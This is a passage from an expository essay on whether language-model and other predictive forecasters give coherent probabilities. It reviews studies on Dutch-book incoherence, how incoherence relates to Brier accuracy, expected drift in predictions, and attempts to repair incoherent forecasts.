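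Asking all 14 questions in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about future political, economic and social events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and axiom. When they asked them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

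So these models can often make coherent forecasts when given the related claims together. It is debatable whether answers from separate chats express one set of credences or are more like the opinions of different people. Either way, a company that let the model set prices in every chat could lose money if those prices were inconsistent, because it would have to honor all of them.

### Do coherent forecasters predict better?

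The more coherent of the 15 models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) had already reported a similar pattern in older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paleka and his colleagues took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, generated logically related ones, and applied ten checks, including the rule for negations and the ratio rule for conditional probabilities. Violations of some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the Brier score, while violations of others were only weakly related to accuracy. The researchers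 left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing, because including them would have inflated the correlation.

They also measure incoherence differently. Their bettor trades with an automated market maker whose payments follow a logarithmic scoring rule, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for a claim and its negation allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, while probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 allow about 0.057. Both pairs score 0.05 by Andrews and Sarkar's measure. Comparisons of how incoherent two forecasters are therefore depend partly on the bets we imagine.

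The correlations are useful for judging forecasts about 2028 today, because checking coherence doesn't require knowing the outcomes. But they don't show that coherence makes a forecaster accurate, because a more capable model may simply be better at both. Accuracy could also lead to coherence, since a forecaster who gave every claim its truth value would be coherent. Andrews describes a study that fits this explanation. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model by rewarding correct forecasts, and it violated the consistency checks less, although the training didn't target them.

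Andrews and Sarkar also note that several of their models have knowledge cutoffs later than the dates in the sample, so the training data may have included what the stocks did. Memory of the outcomes would make a model both more accurate and more coherent, which would strengthen the correlation regardless of how well the model reasons.

The accuracy theorem gives some idea of how much a repair could achieve. A guaranteed profit of 0.002 means that coherent probabilities exist within 0.002 of every answer. Moving to the nearest coherent answers can guarantee an improvement of at most 0.002², or 0.000004, in the average Brier score, which is tiny compared with the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. With a guaranteed profit of 0.199, the guaranteed improvement is between 0.003 and 0.04, depending on how many of the 14 answers need large corrections. Repairing a very incoherent model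 might therefore be well worth it, but the guaranteed gain for the most coherent model is almost zero.

### When a forecaster expects to change its mind

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies incoherence over time. A system is coherent in the paper's sense if its current prediction of a quantity equals the average of the predictions it will make after seeing more data, weighted by how likely it now thinks each result is. This is the ban on expected drift that even radical probabilists accept. If the two differ, a bookmaker can exploit the system with trades like those in the Lewis–Teller book, and the paper calculates how much he can take.

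Their answer uses the total variation distance D between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. They also require the bettor always to have enough money to cover the most she could owe on the contracts she has sold. The largest sure loss, as a fraction of her wealth, is then

$$\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

The person whose credence is 0.30 today but who expects it to average 0.50 tomorrow has D = 0.20. The bookmaker buys tickets from her at 0.30 and sells her contracts on their later price at 0.50, so she loses 0.20 per ticket. If she starts with 1 unit of money and sells α tickets, she has 1 − 0.20α left after today's trades. She needs at least α to cover the tickets, so 1 − 0.20α ≥ α, and α can be at most 1/1.20. Her largest loss is therefore 0.20/1.20, or a sixth of her wealth.

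No other set of trades does better. Let L be a sure loss and let f be her net payoff from the tickets she trades before the update. Each trade is fair when she makes it, so the loss can arise only because f has a higher average under P, which set the prices, than under Q:

$$L\;\le\;\mathrm{E}_P[f]-\mathrm{E}_Q[f]\;\le\;D\,(\max f-\min f).$$

Because she must always be able to cover her debts, the range of f is at most 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to the formula. Even someone who expects to reverse her opinion completely, with D = 1, can lose at most half her wealth this way.

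Few forecasting systems deal with bookmakers, but many choose which data to collect next, and this depends on what they expect to predict later. The aim is to pick the observation that will most reduce uncertainty. If H measures the uncertainty in a prediction and P′ is the prediction after the new observation, two standard formulas for the benefit of observation a are

$$H(P)-\mathrm{E}_a[H(P')]\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(Q_a)-\mathrm{E}_a[H(P')].$$

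The formulas are identical for a coherent system but can rank the candidates differently for an incoherent one, because $Q_a$ depends on which observation the system makes and $P$ doesn't.

Reason and colleagues compared the two formulas in eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated problems. The formulas disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, and the first led to worse choices on average. Greater incoherence tended to distort the first formula more, but it didn't predict the loss from a disagreement, which depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet the average loss per disagreement, measured by a logarithmic score, was 0.030 in one and 0.0035 in the other.

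Accurate models can also be quite incoherent. A version of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, gave the best predictions on seven of eight real datasets. On every classification dataset, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a standard approximation to Bayesian inference, which was nearly coherent but generally less accurate.

### Repairs

Paleka and colleagues built a system to make a language model's forecasts more coherent. It asks the model some questions related to the original one and adjusts the answers until a bettor could no longer profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the system targeted, but not on other checks, and they became no more accurate.

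That result is consistent with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees only a better total score. If a model gives probabilities of 0.90 to a true claim and 0.30 to its negation, moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.80 and 0.20, improves the total score but makes the probability for the original claim less accurate.

Dragonevskiy (2026) reports another test in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint whose results call for some caution. The test moved a small language model's credences to the nearest coherent ones and counted how often the model then favoured the right answer. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent for pairs of paraphrases. Coherence can reduce accuracy in this sense even when it improves the Brier score. If the model gives a true claim a credence of 0.60 in one wording and 0.30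 in another, averaging them to 0.45 improves the total Brier score from 0.65 to 0.605, but the model now favours the wrong answer for both wordings instead of one.

Dragonevskiy also trained the model to resist a bettor. In two of the first four runs, the model became coherent by sacrificing accuracy, and its answers to questions about chains of inference were no better than chance. A model can resist the bettor by giving every claim a credence of 0.50, or by holding extreme opinions that agree with one another but not with the facts. The training worked much better once it also rewarded accuracy with a Brier score. Over ten runs, the typical incoherence between claims and their negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in runs that trained only on the task. Accuracy on factual questions was 84.8 per cent, compared with 83.2. Greater coherence did not lower accuracy here, but the difference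 is well within the variation between runs, so there is no clear sign that it helped.

The strongest evidence that a repair can help comes from Reason and colleagues' work on choosing data. They used a simple regression model that is incoherent because it ignores correlations between its own parameters. It started with 25 observations and chose 100 more, one at a time. With the first formula, it predicted worse than if it had chosen the data at random. With the second, it predicted almost as well as if an exact Bayesian had chosen the data. The model was the same in both cases, so its incoherence must have caused the bad choices.

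Reason and colleagues then kept the first formula and made the model's current predictions agree with its expected later ones for a growing share of the available data. The harm shrank steadily as the incoherence did, and repairing a small random share of the data's predictions removed most of the harm. This is much closer to the evidence a consequentialist wants than a correlation across models. But the benefit came from choosing better data, and it has been shown only in this simple setting. The repair makes current and expected later predictions agree, so it can't correct an error they share.

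Filbry and colleagues found larger effects in language models, although the cause is less clear. Their models played Twenty Questions and tried to identify fictional proteins by choosing experiments. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 0.30 lower than an ideal Bayesian would. Reasoning closed much of the gap, and in the simpler protein task Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal. In that task, the model has the prior and the probability of each result for each protein, so it only has to apply Bayes' theorem. A model that gets the calculation wrong can still report probabilities that add up to 1. Reasoning corrected the calculation as well as any incoherence, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.
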